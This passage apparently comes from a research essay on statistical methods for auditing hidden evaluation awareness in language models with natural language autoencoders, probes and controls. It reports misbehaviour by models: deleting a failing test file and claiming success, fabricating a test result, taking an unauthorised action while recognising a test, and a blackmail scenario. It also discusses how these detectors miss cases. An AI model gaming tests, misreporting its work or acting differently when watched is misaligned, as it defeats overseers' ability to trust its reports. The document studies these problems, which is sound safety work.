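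| Rule | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Typical audit flags | Typical control flags | Lower bound on prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one positive text | 87% | 4.9% | 45 | 20 | 0% |
| At least two positive texts | 60% | 0.12% | 16 | 0 | 0.9% |

The bounds use the same exact limits as the worked audit. The stricter rule misses more cases but gives a better bound, because 400 controls are too few to measure a false-positive rate of 4.9% precisely enough. The improvement would be smaller if false claims also recurred within a transcript, which is likely when they concern the transcript's general theme.

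Further training may not remove confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that unsupported details increased under the standard training method. The two studies used different models and scoring methods, so both results could be correct. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, trains the verbalizer to describe the whole range of activations that would fit its text instead of a single reconstructed vector. This limited the growth of unsupported details across the Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models while keeping the gains in usefulness.

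An average score for a whole text can hide a false claim that triggers a flag. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore measures faithfulness claim by claim and includes an audit of 1,517 claims from a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. An auditor could do the same for the claim that the grader counts as positive.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

A text can allow a good reconstruction of an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, illustrate this with a text claiming both that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor can locate the activation from the mention of those words alone, deleting the claim about softening bad news does not lower the reconstruction score. Replacing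 that claim with a false purpose changes the score only to the extent that the new wording moves the reconstructed vector.

This could produce false positives in an audit of whether a model suspects it is being tested. The activation might encode only that a prompt looks artificial, while the NLA produces text stating that the model believes it is being tested. Šekrst and Geld raise this possibility about Anthropic's measurements.

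The available tests of the reconstructor partly support Šekrst and Geld's argument. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from texts, removing true claims worsened reconstruction more than removing false ones. But removing a false claim on a related subject also worsened it more than removing an unrelated false claim. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score rewards closeness to the activation, not truth. A related false claim can still help reconstruction, since naming the wrong Korean chronicle indicates that the text is about Korean history. Both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is at best a weak check on any single claim.

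Denamganaï's comparisons support the same conclusion. An NLA's texts did little better than chance against rivals with one false claim. The verbalizer and reconstructor might have developed a private code unrelated to the words' ordinary meaning, so Denamganaï had an uninvolved model rewrite the texts without changing their meaning. Rewriting lost only 2.1% of the gap between a correct text and one for another activation, so a private code is unlikely to explain the result. The false claims were about facts a reader could check against the conversation. Claims about a model's beliefs remain untested, and Denamganaï expects them to be harder.

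The best reply to these criticisms comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited NLA texts and observed the model's behaviour. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and the NLA's text at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the words about a rabbit with words about a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The edit worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". In the experiment with random odd numbers, they changed only "reward" to "penalty", so the edit can't have worked by making the model more likely to repeat the new word. This edit also had more effect than a random vector.

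Šekrst and Geld accept these results but interpret them more narrowly. Adding the vector may act like telling the model in a prompt that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that the state influences the choice, but not that the state is a belief. They also point out that the evidence came from changing the model's behaviour, not from the reconstruction score. This seems right and is close to the advice of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who treat NLA texts as hypotheses to check by other methods.

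An auditor could run such edits on a sample of flagged transcripts, but would also need to apply the same vectors to transcripts that lack the property. If the vectors change behaviour there too, a successful edit doesn't confirm that the flag was correct.

### An experiment with positive and negative controls

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, combined most of these controls in one study. The instrument was the model's own testimony instead of a separate reading tool. Ferrara altered the internal computation of eight open models while they processed benchmark questions, then asked each model whether anything had changed. The study had three negative controls:

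- In sham trials, Ferrara asked the same question without altering anything.
- In random-direction trials, Ferrara disturbed the same part of the model with an arbitrary vector.
- In text-only trials, an unaltered copy of the model received only the visible text and judged whether a change had occurred.

No model distinguished real alterations from shams. In the largest set of trials, 11,216 pairs from two models, the probability of ranking an altered trial above its sham was 50.07%, where 50% is chance.

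Mistral-7B reported a change in 94.9% of the altered trials for which it gave a usable answer, but also in 89.5% of the sham trials. Its text-only copy reported a change in 82.6% of cases. Without the sham trials, Mistral-7B would have looked very sensitive. Qwen2.5-7B answered "no change" in both altered and sham trials.

Ferrara used random vectors to test whether models were reacting to disturbance in general. Seven of the eight models reported a change more often after a random disturbance than after the targeted one. Phi-4 reported a change after 58% of random disturbances and 29.5% of targeted ones. However, Ferrara matched the two disturbances by their effect on the output only for Qwen2.5-7B. For Mistral-7B, the random vector had about 40% more effect than the targeted one, and for the other six models Ferrara standardised only the random vector's length.

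Two positive controls made the negative result more informative. A linear probe on the activations detected the alteration with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75% in Mistral-7B, so the activations contained the information needed to report it. Ferrara also trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to report such alterations and tested it on directions that were not in its training data. Its answers were correct in all 100 altered trials and all 100 sham trials.

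As Ferrara notes, zero errors in 100 pairs only puts an upper limit of about 3% on the error rate. The stricter 97.5% limit used in the worked audit is 3.6%. Both limits are above the audit's detection rate of 2.4% (12 flags in 500 transcripts), so an instrument with this record could not support a lower bound above zero on how common the property is. Lowering the upper limit on F to 0.1% would take about 3,700 negative controls with no flags.

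The trained model's task was also easy, because the test alterations were of the same type and in the same place as those in its training. Its success shows that the procedure can detect a strong signal, but not how well it would detect a faint one.

Ferrara's results also show that a decision rule can discard information. Qwen2.5-7B's yes-or-no answers were useless for telling altered trials from shams, but its average stated confidence in "no change" was 0.86 in the shams and 0.62 in the altered trials. A cut-off on confidence would have separated the two somewhat better than chance.

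### Choosing negative controls

Different negative controls detect different causes of false positives, so an audit may need several of them.

| Control | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Similar text without the property | False positives from any cause, at the rate expected in the audit | The auditor needs good evidence that the property is absent |
| The same text processed by a model that lacks the property | Flags based on the text or the reader's own knowledge | The two models may differ in other ways |
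| Random or scrambled activations | Flags that the reader produces whatever the input | Unnatural vectors may lead to nonsense that the grader never flags |
| No activations | Answers suggested by the question or the reader's own knowledge | The tool may behave differently without its usual input |
| A text-only reader | Flags that the visible text could explain | It may also flag true cases |

Swapping real activations between transcripts is informative when the question put to the tool refers to a particular transcript, for example by asking whether the model is hiding a fact about a named topic. It is not informative when the activation is the only input that varies, as with an NLA or an oracle that always gets the same question, because swapping whole sets of activations then moves the flags to different transcripts without changing how many there are.

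A flag can be correct even when a text-only reader flags the same transcript. Suppose the text-only reader also flags 9 of the 12 transcripts. The model may have suspected a test in those 9, because it had access to the same clues. An auditor who wants evidence that doesn't depend on the visible text can count only the other 3, which gives a detection rate of 0.6%. The auditor must still subtract false positives, using the share of negative controls that the instrument flags and the text-only reader does not.

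Only the first control in the table directly estimates the F used in the bound, and its texts must resemble the audited transcripts. Ordinary user conversations are easy to collect, but they may contain few exam questions, artificial scenarios or mentions of grading. If the audited transcripts contain many of these cues, the control texts need them too, for example in conversations where a teacher asks for help writing an exam.

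## Audits of real transcripts: unverbalized evaluation awareness

Developers simulate high-pressure situations to test how a model behaves in them. A model that suspects the simulation may behave better than it would in real use. Claude models sometimes state such suspicions in their reasoning, where anyone reading the transcript can find them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for suspicions that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't state.

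### The study of Claude Opus 4.6

The audits used the detector described earlier, which flags a transcript if a grader judges any of 50 NLA texts positive. A separate grader checked whether the model explicitly stated a suspicion that it was being evaluated.

The researchers ran both graders on seven alignment evaluations, which test for harmful or dishonest behaviour, and nine capability evaluations. Their negative controls were transcripts from internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and random traffic from users who had let Anthropic train on their data. A harder control was user traffic that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or jailbreak attempts, because it looks more like an alignment evaluation.

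The NLA flagged 2 of the 50 Claude Code transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never stated a suspicion.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives three of the rates. The NLA flagged 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions such as deleting important files. It flagged under 1% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic.

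### What the 50-token rule does to the rates

If each text has a probability q of being positive, and the texts are independent, the probability of flagging the transcript is

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰.

If the model suspects a test in a transcript and each text has a 2% chance of being flagged, the sensitivity for the whole transcript is 64%. If the model has no suspicion and each text has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, the false-positive rate is 5%. Small error rates on single texts therefore have a large effect on the error rates for whole transcripts, and the hand check of 186 texts is too small to measure a rate of 0.1%.

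By the formula, if all SWE-bench transcripts were alike, only 0.6% of texts would need to be positive to produce the published 26% detection rate. The same rate could also occur if a quarter of the transcripts had many positive texts and the rest had none.

Counting the positive texts in each flagged transcript would help to separate these cases. If every text in every transcript had a 0.6% chance of being positive, 86% of the flagged transcripts would have exactly one positive text. If a quarter of transcripts had a 10% chance per text, only about 3% of the flagged ones would.

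Assuming independence between texts tends to overstate sensitivity. Suppose the average chance of detection is still 2% per text, but half of the affected transcripts have a 4% chance and the other half have none. Sensitivity then falls from 64% to about 43%. False positives probably cluster too. Both flagged Claude Code transcripts were about evaluations, which suggests that the subject of the conversation triggered the flags, rather than random errors in single texts. The stricter two-text rule would remove few false positives of that kind.

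### Which evaluations exceed the false-positive rate

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the 4% rate from Claude Code as an approximate noise floor and count the evaluations with rates above 5%. But the 4% is 2 out of 50, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 13.7%, so a rate just above 5% could consist entirely of false positives.

Suppose that each of the 16 evaluations also had 50 transcripts, and that the model never suspected it was being evaluated. With a true false-positive rate of 4%, about five evaluations would still exceed 5% by chance, and ten or more would exceed it only about 1% of the time. With a true rate of 8%, well inside the interval, we would expect about twelve to exceed it. The count of ten is therefore good evidence of awareness in at least one evaluation only if the false-positive rate is close to the observed 4%.

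With 50 transcripts per evaluation, at least 13 detections (26%) are needed for the lower limit to exceed 13.7%, the limit set by this control. SWE-bench Verified has a rate of 26%, and its lower limit of 14.6% gives a lower bound on prevalence of about 1%. The 16% rate on the destructive-coding test would correspond to 8 of 50, with a lower limit of 7.2%, so its lower bound on prevalence is zero. At a 16% detection rate, the evaluation would need roughly 1,000 transcripts for its lower limit to exceed 13.7%.

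Comparing the counts directly is a less demanding test because it doesn't assume the worst plausible value for both rates at once. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least as large as 13 of 50 against 2 of 50 would arise about 0.4% of the time, and one at least as large as 8 of 50 against 2 of 50 about 9% of the time.

The true false-positive rate may be well below 13.7%. If the Claude.ai traffic is the right comparison and the false-positive rate is 1%, 8 flags in 50 would support a prevalence of at least 6%. The two flagged Claude Code conversations also arguably have no counterpart in a coding benchmark. Dropping them leaves 0 flags in 48 conversations, which puts the upper limit on the false-positive rate at 7.4%. An auditor who drops false positives after reading them should also read the flagged evaluation transcripts and drop those with the same explanation.

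Better evidence comes from six of the nine alignment evaluations that the researchers re-analysed from the pre-release audit. The NLA flagged almost no transcripts on these six. If it flags affected transcripts at least as often as unaffected ones, its false-positive rate can't exceed the share of all transcripts it flags. Its false-positive rate on these six must therefore be close to zero, even though they also put the model in simulated scenarios.

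That argument doesn't extend to SWE-bench. One of the texts that the grader counted as positive there was "Consistent with swebench task format". The model being audited may have represented only a bug report in a familiar layout, and the reader may have added the benchmark's name from its own knowledge. Ordinary coding sessions rarely give the reader a chance to make that mistake. The Claude Code control is therefore a poor match for the most likely source of false positives on SWE-bench, even though the SWE-bench rate is the easiest to distinguish from that control statistically.

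### Three manipulations and what they establish

Nobody can observe the model's true belief, so the researchers varied conditions that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the NLA's rate changed accordingly. For example, they compared evaluations with deployment traffic.

For the second, the researchers steered the model. They subtracted its activations on a control prompt from those on a matched prompt saying it was being tested, then added a small multiple of the difference at every layer while the model worked. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards testing raised the NLA's rate and steering away lowered it. If steering had no effect and every ordering of the three rates were equally likely, all six orderings would be correct about once in 47,000 tries. In the re-analysed audit transcripts, the model showed enough awareness to reduce on three evaluations,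 and the rates on those fell steadily as the researchers steered harder against it.

For the third, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just synthesised a compound and wanted help identifying it. The NLA's rate was equal or lower on all eleven, though several differences were within noise.

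The realism edits are weak evidence on their own because they change the visible text, which would also reduce the flags of a tool that merely recognised exam questions. Steering does not change the prompt, and steering towards and away from testing had opposite effects, which rules out a general reaction to disturbance. But steering towards testing adds a testing signal to the activations the NLA reads, much like an injected-concept control. Steering away is more informative because it suggests that the original flags depended on something in the activations related to testing.

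All three tests check whether the detection rate moves in the expected direction. The detection rate, πS + (1 − π)F, rises with prevalence π whenever sensitivity S exceeds the false-positive rate F, even if S is low. Suppose a manipulation raises the true prevalence from 10% to 50%, and F is 1%. The detection rate would rise from 9.9% to 45.5% for an instrument with 90% sensitivity and from 1.9% to 5.5% for one with 10% sensitivity, so both would pass.

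Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their measure isn't calibrated, and that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in an evaluation 20% of the time. A model's degree of belief within one transcript also differs from the share of transcripts in which it has a suspicion. To convert the first into the second, an auditor has to decide how strong a suspicion must be to count.

### The blackmail evaluation

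In one alignment test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The test is whether Claude will use the affair to blackmail the engineer. In one transcript, Claude didn't resort to blackmail and stated no suspicion, but an NLA text described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Across this evaluation, however, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model stated its suspicion outright. That proves the instrument missed cases, and it also limits how sensitive the instrument can have been. Let v be the share of transcripts with a stated suspicion. If the grader for stated suspicion is right, prevalence is at least v. Since the detection rate p is at least πS,

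S ≤ p / v.

For example, if the model stated a suspicion in 30% of transcripts and the NLA flagged 18%, the NLA's sensitivity could be at most 60%. Any transcripts with an unspoken suspicion would lower that limit.

The researchers attribute the undercount partly to sampling. Each response ran to several thousand tokens, and the statement of suspicion took up only a small part of it. But they found that the NLA's texts didn't express suspicion even at tokens next to the statement, so reading more tokens would not recover all the missed cases.

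This failure is striking because the suspicion was written in the response, so even text inversion could have produced a flag. The NLA may be better at finding unspoken suspicion, which might be spread across more of a response than a single remark. But since it misses stated suspicions, we can't assume it finds most of the unstated ones. Auditors can get a better lower bound on all suspicion, spoken or not, by counting transcripts that either grader flags and then subtracting false positives.

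An earlier measurement of the same model on the same evaluation gave a very different result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model, describes applying an activation oracle to 50 random tokens per transcript. As before, one positive token was enough to count a transcript as positive. The oracle showed "very high rates" of unverbalized awareness. Steering against awareness nearly eliminated stated suspicion, but the oracle's rate remained fairly high.

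The oracle had the same number of tokens to work with, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain the NLA's low rate. Either the oracle detects suspicion that the NLA's texts omit, or it raises more false alarms. Anthropic did not report a deployment control for the oracle test, and a detector that raises many false alarms would also keep a high rate after steering.

### When relative readings fail

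Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the NLA's rates to compare evaluations or conditions, and not as absolute values. This is sensible advice, but it needs an assumption of its own. If false positives are negligible, the ratio between two detection rates is

p_A / p_B = (π_A / π_B) · (S_A / S_B).

The comparison is reliable only if the detector's sensitivity is about the same in both conditions. Sensitivity evidently differed for the blackmail evaluation, so ranking the evaluations by NLA rate places it too low.

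Response length alone can distort the comparison. Suppose a model suspects a test in 30% of transcripts, and the suspicion is readable at 40 tokens of each affected response, regardless of length. The table treats the 50 sampled tokens as independent and leaves out false positives.

| Response length | Tokens where suspicion is readable | Sensitivity | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 8% | 98% | 30% |
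| 2,000 tokens | 2% | 64% | 19% |
| 8,000 tokens | 0.5% | 22% | 7% |

Someone who used these rates to compare tasks would conclude that evaluation awareness is four times as common in short tasks as in long ones, when it is equally common in both.

In this example, sampling a fixed share of tokens, such as one in 40, would keep sensitivity at about 64% for every response length. But the false-positive rate would rise with length. If each text has a 0.1% chance of a false positive, the rate would be about 1% for a response of 500 tokens and 18% for one of 8,000 tokens, which requires 200 texts. An auditor can correct for either effect if the controls have the same lengths as the audited transcripts.

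The format of a test can also affect how easily the instrument detects suspicion. A model that recognises SWE-bench may represent the benchmark by name, which makes the grader's decision easy, while unease about a contrived scenario may lead to vaguer texts. The measured rate on SWE-bench is about 1.6 times the rate on the destructive-coding test. If the instrument is more than 1.6 times as sensitive to suspicion on SWE-bench, then suspicion is actually more common on the destructive-coding test.

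Comparisons within one evaluation are safer because the task stays the same, but a manipulation can still change the strength of a suspicion without changing how many transcripts have it. In the earlier bell-curve model, halving the strength of the content cut sensitivity from 80% to 23%. A realism edit that halved the strength of every suspicion would therefore reduce the detection rate by more than two thirds without changing prevalence.

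The unverbalized rate also depends on how often a model states its suspicion, which complicates comparisons between models. If two models each suspect a test in 30% of transcripts, but one says so in 5% of all transcripts and the other in 20%, their true unverbalized rates are 25% and 10%. This difference could be large in practice, since Anthropic describes the stated evaluation awareness of Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, as significantly higher than in prior models.

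Even the ranking of models by stated awareness can depend on the test. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic found more stated awareness in Opus 4.8 than in recent models such as Opus 4.7, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong. Comparisons of unspoken awareness are unlikely to be more robust, because detecting it also requires an interpretability tool.

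### Rates in later system cards

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead used the NLA on transcripts from automated audits, in which another model puts the target through invented scenarios. Anthropic first removed transcripts in which the scenario mentioned evaluation or monitoring. It then applied the NLA to one token per turn, the colon after the word "Assistant", where the model often stores information about its coming response.

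The model showed evaluation awareness, stated or unstated, in 7.6% of turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. The rate is higher in longer units. Some unverbalized awareness appeared in 28.7% of conversation branches, where a branch is one conversation as the model sees it. If flags were independent, a 6.5% rate per turn would produce about that figure in branches of five turns. Most full investigations, which can contain several branches, had at least some awareness, though Anthropic notes that some of them end with a debrief that discusses testing openly.

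This study had a much larger negative control, about 2,700 turns from 465 Claude Code transcripts, of which the NLA flagged seven (0.3%). *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the card, breaks the 7.6% down into 6.5% of turns with only unstated awareness, 0.8% with only stated awareness, and 0.3% with both. The NLA flagged the first and third groups, 6.8% of turns, and subtracting the control rate leaves a lower bound of about 6.5%. Allowing for sampling error would lower this bound somewhat.

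The bound is far less vulnerable to random false positives than the bounds for Opus 4.6, but it depends on a control of everyday coding work. Anthropic warns that spurious awareness might be more common in real deployments with higher stakes, which many of the audits simulate. If the false-positive rate on such material were 6.8%, the bound would fall to zero.

The same breakdown gives a rough measure of how often the NLA misses suspicion. The model stated a suspicion in 1.1% of turns, and the NLA flagged about 27% of those turns (0.3% of all turns). If it also caught 27% of unstated suspicions, the corrected estimate would be that the model suspected a test in about 24% of turns.

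That figure could be wrong in either direction. The NLA reads the colon before the model has written anything in that turn, so it may be less likely to detect suspicions that form later, during reasoning. If those suspicions are also more likely to be stated, sensitivity to unstated suspicion would be higher than 27%. But models may mainly state their stronger suspicions, which would make the unstated ones harder to detect and sensitivity to them lower. Rounding in the percentages alone allows anything from 23% to 32%.

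Digital Applied (2026) reviews the system card for the next generation of models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It reports hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes from coding environments with a high risk that the model would try to game the grader. In 6%, the awareness was actively exploitative. The 24% applies only to these environments, not to training as a whole. It also can't be compared with the 26% for Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench, which measures suspicion of being tested in benchmark transcripts.

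*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness and that agreement between evaluators from one model family may reflect shared assumptions.

### Single cases

Many of the NLA findings in system cards are individual examples. An example can establish that something happens at least once, however many other cases the instrument misses. Its strength as evidence depends on whether the detection is correct and how many texts the researchers searched to find it. If each text has a 0.1% chance of producing a false positive, reading 50 texts from each of 1,000 transcripts would yield about 50 false detections, and the most striking of them might look convincing.

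Anthropic guarded against this for Mythos Preview by choosing four examples of evaluation awareness that both the NLA and a separate probe had flagged. In one, the model refused to help buy enriched uranium on an invented darknet market. It discussed the dangers of nuclear proliferation as if they were real, while the NLA's texts described a safety evaluation.

In another case, from training, Anthropic's researchers told Mythos Preview to make five failing tests pass without modifying the test files. The model's fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The NLA's texts referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, which is too often for isolated random errors. However, according to the system prompt, most of the reward came from making the failing tests pass. The model therefore probably knew about the grading, but the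 NLA's references could also have come from the prompt. Anthropic found no sparse autoencoder feature for grader awareness, which it attributes to limits of the autoencoder. It did not test whether the awareness influenced the deletion.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 relies entirely on examples. A Claude-based investigator with an NLA searched transcripts for places where the model's internal states differed from its words. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them. In one pattern, the model recognised an evaluation, did not mention it and behaved well. In another, it recognised an evaluation and took an unauthorised action anyway.

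In the best-documented example, the model fabricated a test result. It rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game in a chat where it could not run code, yet claimed that one version "wins decisively" in its runs. The NLA's texts at those tokens described an invented experiment. The transcript proves that the result was false, but the evidence that the model knew it was inventing the result comes only from the NLA.

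The investigator worked on transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early snapshot of the model, and Anthropic gives no rates for the patterns. Any rates calculated from these transcripts would apply only to the flagged set. To estimate how often the released model knowingly fabricates results, Anthropic would have to run the same search on a random sample of that model's transcripts and on controls in which the reported results were real.

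## Comparing two instruments on the same activations

Anthropic chose its four Mythos Preview examples from cases that both an NLA and a separate probe had flagged. Requiring agreement guards against false positives, but it discards the cases that only one instrument flagged, which matter for estimating prevalence. If one instrument correctly flags a transcript and the other doesn't, the second has missed a case. An auditor can count these misses without knowing the truth about every transcript.

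Suppose a probe flags 40 of 1,000 transcripts, an NLA flags 15, and 10 transcripts are in both sets. If all the flags are correct, the cases divide as follows.

| | NLA flags | NLA doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| Probe flags | 10 | 30 |
| Probe doesn't flag | 5 | Unknown |

### The union of the flags

Together, the two instruments flag 45 transcripts, so prevalence is at least 4.5%. The probe alone would give a lower bound of 4%, and the NLA alone 1.5%. Since there are at least 45 cases, the NLA's sensitivity in this sample is at most 15/45, or 33%, and the probe's is at most 40/45, or 89%.

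Combining the flags also combines the false positives, so the auditor can treat "either tool flags it" as a single instrument and run both tools on the same negative controls. If neither tool flags any of 400 controls, the exact limits from the worked audit give a lower bound on prevalence of 2.4% for the combined instrument and 2.0% for the probe alone.

The gain is small because the NLA adds only five flags, or half a percentage point. If it also adds more than about half a point to the false-positive rate, the bound gets worse. For example, if the NLA flags 3 of the 400 controls and the probe flags none, the bound for the union drops to 1.1%. An auditor should choose between the union and a single tool before seeing the results, since picking whichever gives the higher bound would overstate the confidence.

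### Estimating the cases that neither instrument flags

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and tagging some animals, releasing them, and checking how many animals in a second catch have tags. This method, called capture–recapture, also works with two sets of flags.

Let N be the true number of cases, n₁ and n₂ the numbers that the two instruments flag, and m the number that both flag. The sensitivities are n₁/N and n₂/N. If the instruments detect cases independently, the expected overlap is

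m = N · (n₁/N) · (n₂/N) = n₁n₂/N,

and therefore

N = n₁n₂/m.

In the example, N is 40 × 15/10, or 60, so the estimated prevalence is 6% and about 15 cases were missed by both tools. The probe caught 10 of the NLA's 15 cases, which suggests a sensitivity of two thirds, and 40 divided by two thirds is 60. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) derives this Lincoln–Petersen estimator in the same way and traces it to work by Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930.

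The estimate depends heavily on the overlap, which is often small. With 8 shared flags instead of 10 it would be 75, and with 12 it would be 50. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, a study that combined two sources of case reports, used Chapman's formula, which reduces the bias in small samples:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1.

For the two tools, this gives an estimate of 58.6 cases, with a 95% interval of about 43 to 75. The lower end is impossible if all the flags are correct, because the tools together found 45 cases. The interval relies on a normal approximation, which is poor with so few shared flags, and assumes that the tools' detections are independent.

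### When both instruments find the same easy cases

Two tools that read the same activations are unlikely to be independent. Both will miss a suspicion that the network doesn't represent at the layer they read, and both are more likely to detect a strong suspicion than a weak one.

Suppose case i has a probability aᵢ of being flagged by the probe and bᵢ of being flagged by the NLA, and that the tools err independently on any one case. With enough cases, the estimate approaches

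N · (average a)(average b) / (average of ab).

If cases that are easier for the probe also tend to be easier for the NLA, the two overlap more than they would if their detections were independent, and the estimate is too low. For example, if there are 200 cases, the probe might catch 80% of the easy half and 10% of the hard half, while the NLA catches 40% and 5%. On average, the probe flags 90 cases, the NLA flags 45, and both flag 32.5, so the estimate is about 125.

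*On the estimation of population size* (2017) reports that dependence between two lists is often positive in public health and demography, which makes the Lincoln–Petersen estimate too low. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of death certificates and hospital discharge records, which both tend to include the more severe cancer cases.

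Sun and colleagues measure dependence with an odds ratio, OR. Here it is the odds that the probe flags a case the NLA has flagged, divided by the odds that it flags a case the NLA has missed. The number of unseen cases is then

OR × (probe only × NLA only) / both = OR × 30 × 5/10 = 15 × OR.

| Odds ratio | Unseen cases | Estimated total | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 52.5 | 5.3% |
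| 1 (independent) | 15 | 60 | 6% |
| 3 | 45 | 90 | 9% |
| 10 | 150 | 195 | 19.5% |

The three known counts (10, 30 and 5) fit every row equally well, so Sun and colleagues ask the researcher for a plausible range of odds ratios and report the corresponding range of totals. An auditor who assumes only that the ratio is at least 1 can report 60 as a lower bound, before allowing for sampling error and false positives.

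The total could be much higher. Suppose there are 60 cases that the tools can detect, each independently of the other, and another 240 that neither can detect. The tools would still flag 40 and 15 transcripts, with 10 in common, but the true prevalence would be 30%. The estimate covers only cases that both tools have some chance of detecting.

The estimate also stops being a lower bound if the tools tend to detect different cases. Suppose 50 of 100 cases involve a familiar benchmark and the other 50 a contrived scenario. The probe catches 80% of the benchmark cases and 10% of the others, and the NLA does the reverse. Each tool flags 45 cases, both tools flag about 8, and the estimate is 253 instead of 100. The number of cases flagged by at least one tool, about 82, would still be a lower bound.

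*Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis* reports Chao's lower bound alongside Chapman's estimate and describes the bound as less affected by dependence between sources. In its simplest two-source form, the bound puts the number of unseen cases at f²/(4m) or more, where f is the number of cases found by exactly one source and m is the number found by both. This would raise the total in the example to about 76. But the derivation assumes that each case is equally likely to appear in either source, and the probe here flags nearly three times as many transcripts as the NLA. If the tools were independent and the true total were 60, Chao's bound would exceed the true total.

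A third instrument, such as a sparse autoencoder feature, would help assess dependence between the probe and the NLA. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that assessing dependence between sources always requires at least one additional source. The auditor could check whether the probe and the NLA tend to agree on the cases the third instrument flags. This still wouldn't reveal cases that all three miss.

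### False positives in either set

False positives usually raise the estimate. If 10 of the 30 transcripts flagged only by the probe are false positives, removing them lowers n₁ from 40 to 30 and the estimate from 60 to 30 × 15/10, or 45. These false positives increase n₁ without adding to the overlap, so the estimate is too high by the same factor as n₁.

With enough false positives, the formula can estimate many cases when there are none. Suppose none of the 1,000 transcripts has the property and each tool independently flags 10% of them. Each tool flags 100 transcripts, and both flag about 10 of the same ones, so the formula estimates about 1,000 cases.

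Shared false positives can have the opposite effect. If both tools react to the word "grader", 5 of the 10 shared flags might be wrong. The correct counts would be 35, 10 and 5, which give an estimate of 70. So removing false positives doesn't always lower the estimate, though it always lowers the number of confirmed cases.

### Reading a random sample more closely

*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) deals with both problems through its study design. The researchers wanted to count breast cancer recurrences among patients in a Georgia registry. Existing reports signalled possible recurrences but contained errors, so registrars reviewed the medical records of a random sample of 200 patients. Random sampling made the review independent of the existing reports, and the review showed how many of those reports were correct.

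Their estimate has the form

N = PPV × n₁ + k/ψ,

where PPV is the share of existing flags that the review confirms, k is the number of additional cases it finds among unflagged people, and ψ is the share of unflagged people it covers. An auditor could run the probe on all 1,000 transcripts and then run an NLA on every token of 200 random ones. Suppose the sample contains 8 of the probe's flags and the NLA confirms 6. If it also finds 6 cases among the other 192, the estimate is 0.75 × 40 + 6/0.2, or 60.

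Ge and colleagues could treat the medical review as accurate, but even a full NLA reading will miss cases. If it catches only half of them, both terms are too small and the estimate is half the true total. The estimate is therefore another lower bound, provided the full reading produces few false positives. Its advantage over comparing two ordinary sets of flags is that the bound doesn't depend on whether the tools favour the same cases.

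### What comparisons of probes and text readers have found

In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev (2026) trained an early form of NLA on activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. The decoder's descriptions could identify their activation among 1,000 with 95.7% accuracy, but they were much less reliable for answering specific questions. In six yes-or-no tasks, GPT-5 answered from the description and a linear probe answered from the activation itself. These are the accuracies at the last token of each text.

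| Task | Probe | Text decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of a biography's subject | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language identification | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The probe also scored higher on every task when Chalnev averaged over all tokens. The near-chance result on language came partly from the decoder's English-only training. A version trained on multilingual text scored 78.5%, still well below the probe. So some misses come from gaps in the decoder's training, and others may come from compressing an activation into at most 128 tokens of text.

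Chalnev also gave Qwen arithmetic problems such as "4 * 7 =" and decoded the activation just before the answer into text. For 50 problems with two-digit answers, the text never contained the exact answer and contained its first digit 52% of the time. The 52% overstates the decoder's accuracy, because the decoder mostly produced numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15 whatever the problem. A probe at the same position identified the first digit every time.

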